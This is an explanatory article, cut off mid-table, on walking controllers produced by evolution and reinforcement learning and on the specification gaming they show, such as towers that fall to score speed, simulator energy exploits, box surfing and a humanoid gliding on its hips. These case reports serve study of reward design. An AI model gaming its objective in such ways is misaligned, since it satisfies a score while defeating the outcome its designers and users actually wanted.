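# Walking controllers found by evolution and reinforcement learning: specification gaming and the question of intelligence

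## How a search finds a walking controller, and what the dispute is about

A walking controller is a rule that sets the motor commands of a legged body at each moment. Engineers can write the rule by hand or have a computer search for one. For a search, they choose a body, usually a simulated one, and a number that measures success, such as the distance the body covers. A program then changes the controller over many trials to increase that number. The two main methods are evolutionary algorithms, which score many candidate controllers, copy the best with random changes and repeat, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts one controller by trial and error towards actions that earned more reward. Either method can produce a body that walks without anyone having described walking to the program, but it can also produce one that gets a high score by somersaulting, sliding or dragging itself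 along. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results, particularly whether they are evidence of intelligence.

### Body, simulator, controller and score

The body is a set of rigid parts connected by joints, which are driven by motors or simulated muscles. In *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, Reil and Husbands (2002) used a very simple body, with two legs joined by a link and no trunk or arms. Each hip could swing front to back and side to side, and each knee could bend, which made six movements to control. The legs ended in small spheres because real feet would have enlarged the search and slowed the computation.

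A physics simulator is a program that calculates, in short time steps, how a walker's parts move under gravity, motor forces and contact with the ground. Researchers train in simulation because it is fast. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that simulations often run much faster than real time, which allows far more trials than a physical machine could survive, but rarely match the real world exactly.

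The controller in Reil and Husbands's biped was a network of ten artificial neurons, each connected to all the others. Such a network is recurrent, meaning that its outputs feed back in as inputs, so it can keep up a rhythm without outside input. The controller was modelled on the central pattern generator, the kind of nerve circuit that produces rhythmic limb movement in vertebrates and many invertebrates. Every 0.02 seconds the program updated each neuron's activity from the weighted outputs of the others. Six of the neurons were motor neurons. The output of each, between 0 and 1, set a target angle for one joint movement, and a simulated damped spring pulled the joint towards that angle. The network received no information about the body's posture or the ground. Its behaviour was determined by a little over a hundred numbers (the connection weights, plus a time constant and a bias for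 each neuron), and the search only had to find good values for these.

The score, which evolutionary researchers call fitness, was the straight-line distance between the body's starting point and its position when the trial ended. A trial lasted at most 50 seconds, but it ended sooner if the body's centre of gravity sank below a set height. Such a condition is called a termination rule.

### The evolutionary loop

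A run begins with 50 networks with random parameters. The program has each network control the body from an upright stance, with every neuron starting at zero, and records its score. Reil (2003) explained in a conference talk, *Animate characters by evolving them*, that most of these initial networks do not move the body at all and a few manage a tiny step.

The program then ranks the 50 networks, deletes the lower half and replaces it with copies of the upper half. It randomly changes an average of one number per network, usually by a small amount, so most offspring behave much like their parents and a few do slightly better or worse. The new networks go through the same trials. Reil and Husbands repeated this for 120 generations, up to 6,000 trials per run, and did 100 runs from different random starts.

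The search never examines why a network did well. It needs only that small changes in a network's numbers often make small changes in the distance travelled, because selection can then accumulate improvements. Scores in the successful runs rose gradually, which Reil and Husbands took as a sign that their networks had this property.

Ten of the 100 runs produced a stable walker, meaning one that stayed up for the full 50 seconds and kept going indefinitely in further trials. The stable walkers covered 20.6 metres on average. The best controllers from the other 90 runs averaged 7.9 metres before the termination rule stopped them. Gaits (repeating patterns of limb movement) varied widely. Some bodies walked backwards, some kept their knees straight and some took uneven strides. Several looked rather human, although the score did not reward that.

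In most of the failed runs, the network's activity went from its starting values to a resting state without becoming rhythmic, and the body moved only a short distance during that change. When Reil and Husbands added a reward for cyclic activity, the share of successful runs rose from 10% to 80%. Computer time fell by much less, because the termination rule already ended failing trials early.

Reil recalled setting up the first simulation one evening, hoping for something that walked in a straight line, and finding the next morning a result that sent the team "back to the drawing board". In a magazine article by Johnson (2003), in *Emerging Technology*, Reil said that some creatures crawled or did somersaults instead of walking, and the team responded by adding the rule about the centre of mass. This is a developer's recollection, with no count of how often it happened. Johnson also describes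 a larger set-up than the 2002 paper does (700 parameters and 100 characters per generation, with each new generation made up of 20 altered copies of the winners' networks and 80 new random ones), so the article probably concerns a different version of the program. The story is still consistent with the paper, in which Reil and Husbands justify their height rule as a penalty on both falling and "grotesque movements".

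### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning needs the same materials, but it also uses what happens inside a trial. A standard exercise is Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a task in a software library that researchers use to compare learning methods. The body has a torso, two legs and two arms, with 17 motorised hinge movements. Every 0.015 seconds the controller, which this field calls a policy, takes in 348 numbers describing positions, speeds and forces, and puts out 17 torques. The program then pays a reward:

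reward = 5 for staying up + 1.25 × forward speed − a cost for large torques − a cost for hard contacts

A trial lasts up to 1,000 steps (15 seconds) and ends early if the torso drops below 1 metre or rises above 2 metres.

Learning then goes round a loop. The controller does not put out one fixed command for each situation. It puts out a spread of likely commands, and the program draws one at random, so that each trial contains small experiments. The program records every situation, command and reward. For each command it adds up the rewards that came afterwards, usually counting later ones a little less:

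G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ slightly below 1

The program compares G, the reward earned over the rest of the trial, with V, an estimate of what the controller normally earns from that situation. If G is larger than V, the program adjusts the controller's numbers to make the same command more probable in that situation. If G is smaller, it makes the command less probable. In the simplest version, each number changes by a small constant × (G − V) × the rate at which the logarithm of the command's probability changes with that number. Suppose the controller usually applies a torque of 0.1 at the knee in some posture, the random draw gives 0.2, and the rest of the trial goes better than expected. The usual torque for that posture then moves a little towards 0.2. If the search succeeds, thousands or millions of these small changes add up to a gait.

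Most work on legged robots uses this scheme. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, report that researchers now commonly train walking controllers entirely in simulation, predominantly with proximal policy optimisation, a variant of the scheme that keeps each adjustment small. Such a controller typically outputs target positions for the joints, as Reil and Husbands's network did, and a lower-level motor controller produces the torques.

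The termination rule saves time and also affects what the controller learns. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, falls, and thrashes on the ground for the rest of the trial, losing reward for wasted energy. The method scores each action by everything that follows it, so the thrashing lowers the scores of the good steps. Ending the trial at the fall removes that noise. It also changes which movements earn more reward. Ignoring small penalties, a humanoid in Gymnasium's task collects 5,000 points by standing still for a whole trial and 6,250 by walking at 1 metre per second. A forward dive at 3 metres per second that ends the trial after one second collects about 580.

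Evolution and reinforcement learning differ mainly in how much information they use from each trial. Reil and Husbands's algorithm reduced up to 50 seconds of movement to a single score, changed the controllers at random, and then selected among the results. A reinforcement learning algorithm receives a reward at every step, credits it to particular commands, and computes the direction in which to change the controller, so it usually needs fewer trials. Evolution can work with a score that arrives only at the end of a trial, and it keeps many different controllers at once, whereas reinforcement learning normally refines one.

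*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a recipe that trains a walking controller for two commercial humanoid robots in 15 minutes on one graphics card by running thousands of simulated copies of the robot in parallel. "Sim-to-real" means taking a controller trained in simulation and running it on a physical robot. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) needed only 14 minutes' worth of samples to train controllers for simulated versions of the same two robots. That figure measures the experience the learner collected rather than the training time, and it matters to anyone who hopes to train directly on a real robot.

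### What "without being told how" means

People often say that these controllers learn to walk without anyone telling them how, which is accurate for the simplest scores. Reil and Husbands's score depends on where the body is and how high its centre of gravity is. Gymnasium's reward depends on torso height, forward speed, torques and contact forces. Neither has a term for legs, steps, alternation or balance, and the search uses no human demonstrations. A body that covered the same distance on its elbows, at a permitted height, would get the same distance score.

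The designer still supplies a great deal, as a comparison of the two set-ups makes plain.

| What the designer supplies | Reil and Husbands | Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Two legs and a link, six joint movements, no feet | Torso, arms and legs, 17 hinge movements |
| Sensors | None for straight-line walking | 348 numbers on positions, speeds and forces |
| Motors | Springs that pull joints to target angles | Torques within fixed limits |
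| Simulator | MathEngine | MuJoCo |
| Score | Distance from the start | Staying up and forward speed, less two costs |
| Termination rule | Centre of gravity too low | Torso below 1 metre or above 2 metres |
| Longest trial | 50 seconds | 15 seconds |

Some of these choices solve part of the problem of walking. Reil and Husbands set the limits on the joint angles by hand, and those limits alone ruled out many odd postures. Their springs kept the legs from buckling under the body's weight, which the network would otherwise have had to do. They chose a recurrent network because such networks tend to produce rhythms. The extra reward for cyclic activity, which sharply raised the success rate, came close to a hint about how to walk.

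Controllers for real robots usually get more hints than that. Frey and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often needs extensive reward shaping, meaning extra reward terms for intermediate behaviour, and that some researchers have the robot imitate recordings of people or animals. The main term often differs too. According to Bohlinger and Peters, locomotion rewards typically track the speed of the robot's base, so the robot scores highest by matching a requested speed, not by going as fast as it can. How much a walking robot worked out for itself therefore depends on the terms in its score, which a video of the robot does not show.

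### Specification gaming, and two ways to do it

Reil's somersaulting creatures are an example of specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reil used distance as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for walking, and the somersaults increased the distance without producing a walk.

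The definition refers to somebody's intention, so an observer cannot tell from the movement alone whether gaming has occurred. The same crawl would be a success for an engineer who wanted a robot to pass under a low beam. Krakovna and colleagues similarly write that a loophole is a good sign when someone is testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the objective it was given, but that it is a problem with the specification when someone wants the task done. They place surprising solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and say that no objective method separates the two.

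A clearer distinction is whether a movement is physically possible. Movements that score well only because the simulator gets the physics wrong are simulator exploits. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which they attribute to a simulator bug. Other movements, such as crawling and somersaulting, are physically possible but unintended. Karl Sims's simulated block creatures of the 1990s, a well-known early case, included both kinds.

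Existing collections of cases make similar but slightly different distinctions. Lehman and colleagues separate misspecified fitness functions from what they call unintended debugging, in which evolution exposes a fault in software or hardware. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from environments that are too loosely constrained, and acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. Their environment group includes physical behaviour as well as bugs. In one case, simulated hide-and-seek players won by running away for ever across a playground without walls.

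Sorting cases by physics has the advantage that an experiment can settle a doubtful one. Researchers can rerun the controller with a finer time step, in another simulator or on a real machine. A movement that depended on a simulator error should lose most of its score, while a physically possible one should keep much of it. The distinction is not always clear, because every simulator approximates friction and impact, and a legitimate gait may also depend on those approximations. Reil and Husbands warned that their own walkers, which nobody would call cheats, might have trouble on a real robot if the physics engine was not accurate enough. For many of the best-known cases, nobody has published such a rerun, and the label rests on someone's interpretation of a video.

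### What the dispute is about

Hardly anyone disputes what happened in Reil's simulation. Given a body and a score, the search found ways of moving that the team had not planned and then had to rule out. Some people call that problem-solving. Dharna and colleagues hold that reward-driven algorithms can be creative and invent new knowledge, and Johnson called the computer running Reil's algorithm "genuinely creative". Others see only search, a procedure that makes changes and keeps whatever raises a number, even if the result is a fall. Lehman and colleagues take a position in between. They call evolution creative because its products are new and work, but add that it lacks foresight and intention. Part of the disagreement is about what the word "intelligent" should apply to. Reil applied it to the controller, explaining that a simulated body without one drops like a rag doll because "there's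 no intelligence in it". Johnson traced the figure's intelligence to "some clever programming", which points to the designer, but credited the creativity to the machine that ran the search. The controller, a ten-neuron network that cannot sense the ground, may have a weaker claim to the word than the search that found it or the two researchers who chose the body, the springs and the score. Showing that one of these is intelligent would not settle whether the others are.

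## Case reports: movement that exploits errors in simulated physics

Most published accounts of simulator exploits come from two collections of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues compiled the first by asking for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 and included 32 in the later version of their paper, which first appeared in 2018 and came out in a journal in 2020. The researchers behind those 32 stories became co-authors. Dharna and colleagues published a sequel in August 2026 that covers machine learning more broadly. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are previously undocumented first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. The other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts, and the team sometimes wrote to the original researchers for details. Only a few stories in either collection concern bodies that move.

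### What an anecdote can establish

The collections are good evidence that a behaviour occurred, and fairly good evidence of how it worked, because the person reporting it usually watched the simulation and fixed the fault. Sims, who made the block creatures, co-authored the first collection, which describes them more than twenty years after the runs. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, also points viewers to a film reel of "bloopers", outtakes in which creatures had found unexpected ways to cheat.

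Neither collection shows how often such exploits occur. The organisers asked for surprises, so people did not send in runs in which a creature swam normally. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their examples that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but if enough people were running experiments, the collection would look much the same whether one run in ten produced an exploit or one in ten thousand. Reil and Husbands's count of 10 stable walkers in 100 runs does give a success rate for walking, because it includes the failures. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners next, and note that a survey would also depend on self-reports.

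The lists of examples overlap, so their totals can't be added together. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by April 2020, partly by merging older lists, and Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all co-wrote the 2026 sequel. The anecdotes also tend to leave out the time step, the friction settings and the number of runs, which are needed to repeat the result. Researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance, fix it and publish only the later experiments.

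Lehman and colleagues also raise the problem of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Many of the exploits are easy to understand afterwards, so a reader may conclude that the researchers should have seen them coming. Lehman and colleagues ask for some leeway here and argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That seems reasonable, though researchers can also remember more surprise than they felt, especially when the story has become a favourite. How surprised the researchers were has no bearing on whether a movement depended on a physics error.

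### Energy from the time step

A physics simulator estimates how each part moves during a time step (Δt). The simplest technique, the Euler method, assumes that speed and acceleration stay constant during the step. This is nearly true for slow movements, but when a part swings back and forth, the error always adds a little energy at each step.

Sims's simulator used the Euler method at first. When Sims tried to evolve swimmers, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. According to Lehman and colleagues, the method's errors accumulated into "free energy" that drove the bodies through the water at unrealistic speeds.

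The size of the error is easy to work out for a part that swings as if on a spring. Let x be its distance from the middle of the swing, v its speed, and ω its angular frequency (2π times the number of swings per second). The spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²x. One Euler step then produces

new x = x + vΔt

new v = v − ω²xΔt

The energy of the part, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into that formula gives

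new E = ½[(v − ω²xΔt)² + ω²(x + vΔt)²]

Multiplying out the brackets produces two terms in xv, which cancel. What remains is

new E = E × (1 + ω²Δt²)

An ideal spring would keep E constant, but the Euler method increases it at every step. If ωΔt is 0.1, E grows by 1% a step and reaches about 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps. The next table shows the effect of speed with a time step of 0.01 seconds.

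| Swings per second | ωΔt | Energy gained per step | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.04% | 1.04 times the original |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 1% | 2.7 times |
| 4.8 | 0.3 | 9% | about 5,500 times |

A fast twitch gains far more energy from the error than a slow paddling stroke, which gains almost none. No simulated creature would reach the last figure, because drag from the simulated water takes energy from its moving parts. But twitching still yields a net gain as long as drag removes less energy than the error adds. Lehman and colleagues give neither the time step nor the twitch rate, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than reconstruct Sims's runs.

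The formula also suggests why evolution could find this exploit gradually, since a flipper that beats slightly faster gains slightly more free energy and scores better. Small parts could also accelerate faster than large ones, because in Sims's system a joint's maximum strength grew with the cross-section of the parts it connected, while their mass grew with their volume.

Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method (Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg), which samples the acceleration several times within each step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. Once this and other faults were fixed, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed physical laws.

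Another remedy is to keep a simple method and shorten the step, but the simulation then takes longer to run. In the middle row of the table, halving the step to 0.005 seconds reduces the growth over one second from 2.7 times to about 1.65 times, and doubles the computing. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, faced the same choice when they rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs around 2000. They used a commercial physics engine from MathEngine and usually set the step at 0.05 seconds. A run of 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations took four to eight hours, and would have taken days with a step ten times shorter.

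At that setting some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve, even though Taylor and Massey had tried to limit the forces at the joints. Numerical errors built up until the creature "exploded", its parts flying off in random directions. Taylor and Massey stopped the trial and disqualified any creature that triggered more than a set number of engine warnings or whose parts reached implausible speeds. Otherwise some exploding creatures might have done well, since the scores rewarded movement. Checks like these catch gross failures, but a creature that gained half a per cent of energy at each step could probably pass them. Taylor and Massey thought that every engine then available had weaknesses of this kind and that an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably run into them.

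Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem with soft robots, simulated bodies made of cells, some of which swell and shrink like muscle. Evolution chose both the shape and the materials of each body. To save computing time, the simulator estimated the time step it needed from the number of cells, so smaller bodies got longer steps. Lehman and colleagues report that bodies evolved to have only a few cells, which made the step so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

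The arithmetic resembles that of the swimmers. Suppose a cell of mass m is just above the ground and moving down at speed v when a time step begins. At the next check it may be as much as vΔt below the surface. If the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness k, a spring compressed to that depth holds energy ½kv²Δt², although the cell has lost no speed in compressing it. The total energy has grown by a factor of 1 + (k/m)Δt², which is the Euler factor with k/m in place of ω². Sims's swimmers gained energy through a larger ω, and Cheney's robots through a larger Δt. The researchers had tied Δt to body size, which unintentionally let the search change it.

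Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the time step was calculated. Because they made all three changes, it is unclear which of them ended the vibrating. The minimum size restricts the robots' bodies and does not change the simulated physics.

### Forces with nothing to push against

Sims also tried to evolve jumpers, and some of them got off the ground by hitting themselves. When the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the whole creature into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the result to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". They do not identify the faulty line of code, but the jumps violated basic mechanics. Two parts of a body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cannot lift the body's centre of mass, so an animal has to push on the ground to jump.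 Sims patched this fault too.

The same principle applies to box surfing, a reinforcement learning case and the best documented of these. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a team at OpenAI trained two sides to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the simulator behind Gymnasium's humanoid. The hiders earned +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the reverse. Players could grab, move and lock boxes and ramps, but they earned no direct reward for doing so.

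The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps so that seekers could not use them to climb in. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that after about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp to get on top of the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The players have no legs, and the simulator moves them by applying a force directly to their bodies, even when they are not standing on the floor. A seeker on top of a box could therefore hold on to the box and push itself along, moving the box with it. A person standing on a real box cannot do this, because pushing forward with their feet pushes the box back equally hard.

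The hiders learned to counter box surfing by locking the boxes as well, so the contest went on without a patch. The researchers counted surfing among the six stages of strategy that their paper presents as its main result, and they write in *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the work, that they had not known their environment supported some of the six. The same movement therefore appears in the literature as both a loophole and an achievement. The label "error" also fits it less well than it fits Sims's swimmers, because the simulator correctly computed the rule its programmers had written. That rule was a simplification that nobody had expected to matter at the top of a ramp. Surfing also let the seekers find the hiders, which is what their reward was for.

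### Walls, ramps and an unexplained slide

NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players train squads of robots that evolved during play. Players were supposed to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots "consistently" evolved a wiggle that carried them up the vertical face of the wall and over it. The cause was a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the team fixed it, the robots evolved to walk round the walls as intended. The report gives no count, and none of these anecdotes is more precise about frequency.

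In hide-and-seek, the hiders also exploited a fault in the walls. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' explanation that hiders pushed ramps into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that the ramps went through the wall and out of the game. This helped the hiders because seekers needed ramps to get over walls. The cause is probably similar to the one for Cheney's robots. Many simulators allow two objects to overlap slightly and then push them apart, and an object that is already far enough into a wall can come out on the wrong side.

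The evidence is thinnest for the walker that hooked its legs together and slid. Krakovna and colleagues took it from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet, in which a roughly human figure made of blocks folds its legs into a W underneath it and slides away on its side. They blame a bug but do not identify it or report a patch. The simulator may have been pushing the crossed legs apart at every step and turning the push into forward motion, much as Sims's jumpers were thrown upwards. Or the figure may have been shuffling along a floor with little friction, which would be unintended but physically possible. Unless somebody reruns the controller with a shorter time step and realistic friction, the case shows little more than that a search for walking can end in sliding.

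### What an exploit is worth outside its simulator

Nobody built a physical twitching swimmer or vibrating soft robot to test whether it would work. The evidence that these movements depended on faults is that they stopped when someone fixed the simulator, and that a real body cannot gain energy from the way a simulator divides time into steps. This evidence is convincing for the swimmers and the wall-walkers.

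In an example from outside locomotion, Robert Feldt in 1997 evolved programs to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that favoured low mechanical stress. The search almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores. According to Lehman and colleagues, these programs created forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which was scored as no stress. On a real carrier, the same programs would have subjected the aircraft and its pilot to an enormous force.

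Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found the same weakness in a learned simulator. They trained a neural network to predict the video game Doom, and then trained a controller entirely inside those predictions. Dharna and colleagues report that the controller moved in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from firing and put out fireballs that were already forming, which is not possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller strays into situations unlike those the network was trained on, where the network's predictions are wrong, and so it fails in the actual game.

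In each of these cases, the search found a real property of the program, not of the water, ground or monsters it simulated. Such discoveries can be useful. Feldt's experience, for example, contributed to the use of evolutionary search to test software, now a field of its own. Lehman and colleagues also advise researchers to regularly watch what their simulated solutions do, because no one can tell from the score alone that a creature is vibrating on the floor.

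Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator exploits matter even to people who will never use a simulator, because a simulator bug is only one example of a false assumption. The designer of a real traffic system, for instance, might assume without thinking about it that the routing software has no security holes. This example is hypothetical, but Reil and Husbands had a similar worry about moving their own walkers to a real robot, even though the walkers' gaits were unremarkable.

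## Case reports: movement that is physically possible but not what was wanted

In several well-known cases, the search found a movement that a real body could probably make but that the researchers did not want. A better physics engine would not have prevented these movements, so the researchers had to change the score, the conditions of the trial or the body. It is also harder to say that anything went wrong, because the movements met the scoring criterion.

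### Sims's falling towers

Sims's first land creatures are the standard example. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims scored each creature on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping that limbs or snake-like movement would evolve. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and they reached a high speed by falling over at the start of the trial. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

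A simple calculation shows how well falling can pay. The figures are illustrative, since Lehman and colleagues give neither the heights nor the speeds of the creatures. Take a uniform, rigid tower of height L whose foot does not slip. When it stands, its centre is directly above its foot. When it lies flat, its centre is L/2 to one side. Over ten seconds the average speed is therefore

(L/2) ÷ 10 = L/20 metres per second

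A tower 4 metres tall scores 0.2 metres per second, which beats any creature that crawls more slowly than that.

Sims's algorithm changed the creatures' bodies as well as their controllers, so it could make them taller. A tower that is 10% taller scores 10% more without moving any joints, whereas a crawler usually has to coordinate several joints to move forward. But a tower can fall only once, so longer trials lower its average speed. In a trial of T seconds, a tower of height L averages L/(2T). Over 100 seconds, the 4-metre tower would average only 0.02 metres per second and score lower than a very slow crawler.

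A creature that somersaulted was probably using its muscles as well as its height. If a tower of height L fell, rose onto its other end and toppled again, its centre of mass would finish 3L/2 from where it started, three times as far as after a single fall. But standing up again takes as much energy as the first fall released, and the tower loses some of that energy when it hits the ground, so the creature's joints would have to supply the difference.

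Sims solved this by letting the creatures fall before scoring began. The program ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at a stable minimum height. A tower then began its trial lying down, with no stored energy left. Swimmers could score by giving themselves a single push at the start, so Sims gave more weight to their speed in the last part of the trial. In contests between two creatures for a cube, some evolved to be very tall and fell on it, so Sims made taller creatures start further back.

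The falling towers had the highest average speed over ten seconds, which was what the test measured. Sims used "walking" for any kind of movement over land, and accepted creatures that shuffled, hobbled, moved like inchworms or rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air. But he wanted a gait that could continue, and an average over ten seconds does not distinguish such a gait from a single fall.

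### Krcah's jumpers

In 2008 Peter Krcah, working with a different simulator, bred block creatures to jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues describe two scoring methods he tried. The first measured the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that did not move.

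The tower scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start. Suppose a jumper is 15 centimetres tall and its centre of gravity is halfway up, at 7.5 centimetres. A 7-centimetre jump raises that centre to 14.5 centimetres. A motionless column 30 centimetres tall has its centre at 15 centimetres, so it scores higher.

Krcah then scored creatures by the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that had been lowest at the start. Static towers now scored nothing, because their lowest block never left the ground. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better than before, but when Krcah watched them, they were not jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, so that the foot, which was the block being measured,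 swung up into the air.

If the comparison was with the 7-centimetre jumps, the foot rose to about 70 centimetres. Most of the energy probably came from the creature's initial height, as it did for Sims's towers. A heavy head releases a lot of energy as it falls, and lifting a thin pole takes little of it.

The loophole existed because the second score tracked the height of one block chosen at the start. Sims had scored jumpers on the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, an upside-down pole with its head on the ground scores zero. Lehman and colleagues do not say how Krcah closed the loophole.

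Both creatures met Krcah's scoring criteria without jumping. The static tower had a high centre of gravity, and the pole lifted its lowest block far off the ground. The second failure was more dangerous because a nearly tenfold improvement is what a researcher hopes to see. A researcher could not tell from the scores alone that the creatures had stopped jumping.

In reinforcement learning, closing one loophole has also opened another. *DeepWalk* (2021) describes training a two-legged robot to walk in any direction. Without a reward for lifting the feet, a controller could learn to lift them as little as possible, which was stable in simulation but made the real robot drag its feet. When the researchers rewarded foot height, the simulated robot walked on the outer edges of its feet, which raises the middle of each foot while the edge stays on the ground. A 20-degree tilt raises the middle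 of a 10-centimetre-wide foot by about 1.7 centimetres. The researchers then added the foot's sideways tilt to the same reward term to discourage this.

Dharna and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should not trust a new objective even after extensive testing. Lehman and colleagues, judging from experience rather than a count, think the most common surprises in digital evolution probably come from a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they did select.

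### The humanoid that moved on its hips

A termination rule is part of what the designer asks for. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives the goal of its humanoid task as to "walk forward as fast as possible without falling over". The reward for speed covers the first part of this goal, and the second part depends largely on limits on the robot's height. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* classes a robot outside its limits as "unhealthy", and users set the limits to suit the height of their own robot. The example for a four-legged robot allows only heights from 0.48 to 0.68 metres.

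The exact wording of such a rule decides which movements the search can explore. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tested two versions in its humanoid experiments. One ended the trial when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet, and the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Read literally, the first would let a humanoid carry on while lying at full length, and the second would not. The paper reports that the humanoid, which has many joints, tended to exploit gaps in the task specification or get stuck on mediocre solutions, with "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Runs that differed only in their random starting point produced different gaits. Some of these gaits scored worse, but others did not, which suggested that they were alternative solutions to the same task.

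The search described by Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, was designed to find such alternatives. A quality-diversity algorithm looks for many good controllers that behave differently, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for one. The team sorted gaits by duty factor, the fraction of time that a given foot touches the ground:

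duty factor of a foot = (time steps in which it touches the ground) ÷ (all time steps in the trial)

The program builds a grid with the left foot's duty factor (the fraction of time it is on the ground) along one axis and the right foot's along the other, and searches for the best controller for each cell. The score rewards forward progress and stability and penalises energy use. The controller in one cell makes a humanoid jump forward quickly, with its left foot on the ground 30% of the time and its right foot 22%.

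The team expected the corner of the grid where both values are zero to be unreachable, which is reasonable for a body that has to stay upright. Over a long trial, the ground must push up on the body with an average force equal to its weight. If the torso has to stay high, the feet are the only parts likely to touch the ground, so they have to provide this force. Jumping lifts the feet only briefly, since a jump that raises the body by half a metre lasts about 0.64 seconds.

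The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that they had wondered what the algorithm would find without the height rule. When they removed it, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, "kind of like it's gliding on the ground". Both feet had duty factors close to zero because the hips carried the weight.

To save time and keep the aftermath of a fall out of the scores, researchers end a trial as soon as the torso drops. They did not intend the rule to prevent this movement, but under it a controller that began to slide on its hips would never have collected the reward for continuing. Ordinary training would therefore not have revealed that sliding was a solution. Dharna and colleagues describe such a rule as a filter that suppresses other functional solutions.

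Dharna and colleagues group the hip-gliding humanoid with the hide-and-seek players under weaknesses of the environment, and at one point describe both as exploiting bugs in the physics engine. Nothing in the researchers' account of the humanoid points to a bug, and a person sitting on a smooth floor can also shuffle along without using their feet. However, the researchers report no speed or friction setting, and no test in another simulator or on a real robot. Hip-gliding is probably an unintended but physically possible solution, though how well it would work on a real floor is unknown.

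For Batra and colleagues, the result was more a success than a failure. They were looking for as many kinds of movement as possible, and the search found one where they had expected none. Someone who wanted a robot to walk to the door would have to reject the same controller. Dharna and colleagues compare the case with a six-legged robot whose evolved controller moved it upside down, also without using its feet.

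### Drifting, twisting and a leg that stayed down

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives a more detailed case than the anecdotes, which rarely include the formula for the score. Working alone with a laptop, Bora trained one controller for a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall, adding abilities over four stages that took about 14 hours in total. The results come from a single training lineage, in simulation and with one random seed, so they cannot show how common the faults are, though the arithmetic behind the faults does not depend on the seed.

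The first fault concerned standing still. The controller received a requested speed c, and the reward for matching it with the actual speed v was

exp(−(c − v)²/σ²), with σ = 0.5

This formula gives a reward of 1 for a perfect match and less as the error grows. When the requested speed is zero and the robot drifts at 0.2 metres per second, the reward is still exp(−0.04/0.25), or 0.85. Bora found that a controller trained with this reward crept forward every time it was told to stand still.

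This happens because the reward curve is flat at its peak. When the drift speed v is near zero, the reward lost by drifting is about v²/σ², which shrinks much faster than v. If drifting brings any benefit proportional to v, for instance because a robot balances more easily while stepping, that benefit exceeds the loss at low enough speeds. Bora therefore added a penalty of 1.5 times the drift speed, applied only when the requested speed was zero. The table compares the two penalties, assuming a tracking reward weight of 1.

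| Drift (metres per second) | Tracking reward | Reward lost by drifting | Added linear cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.852 | 0.148 | 0.30 |

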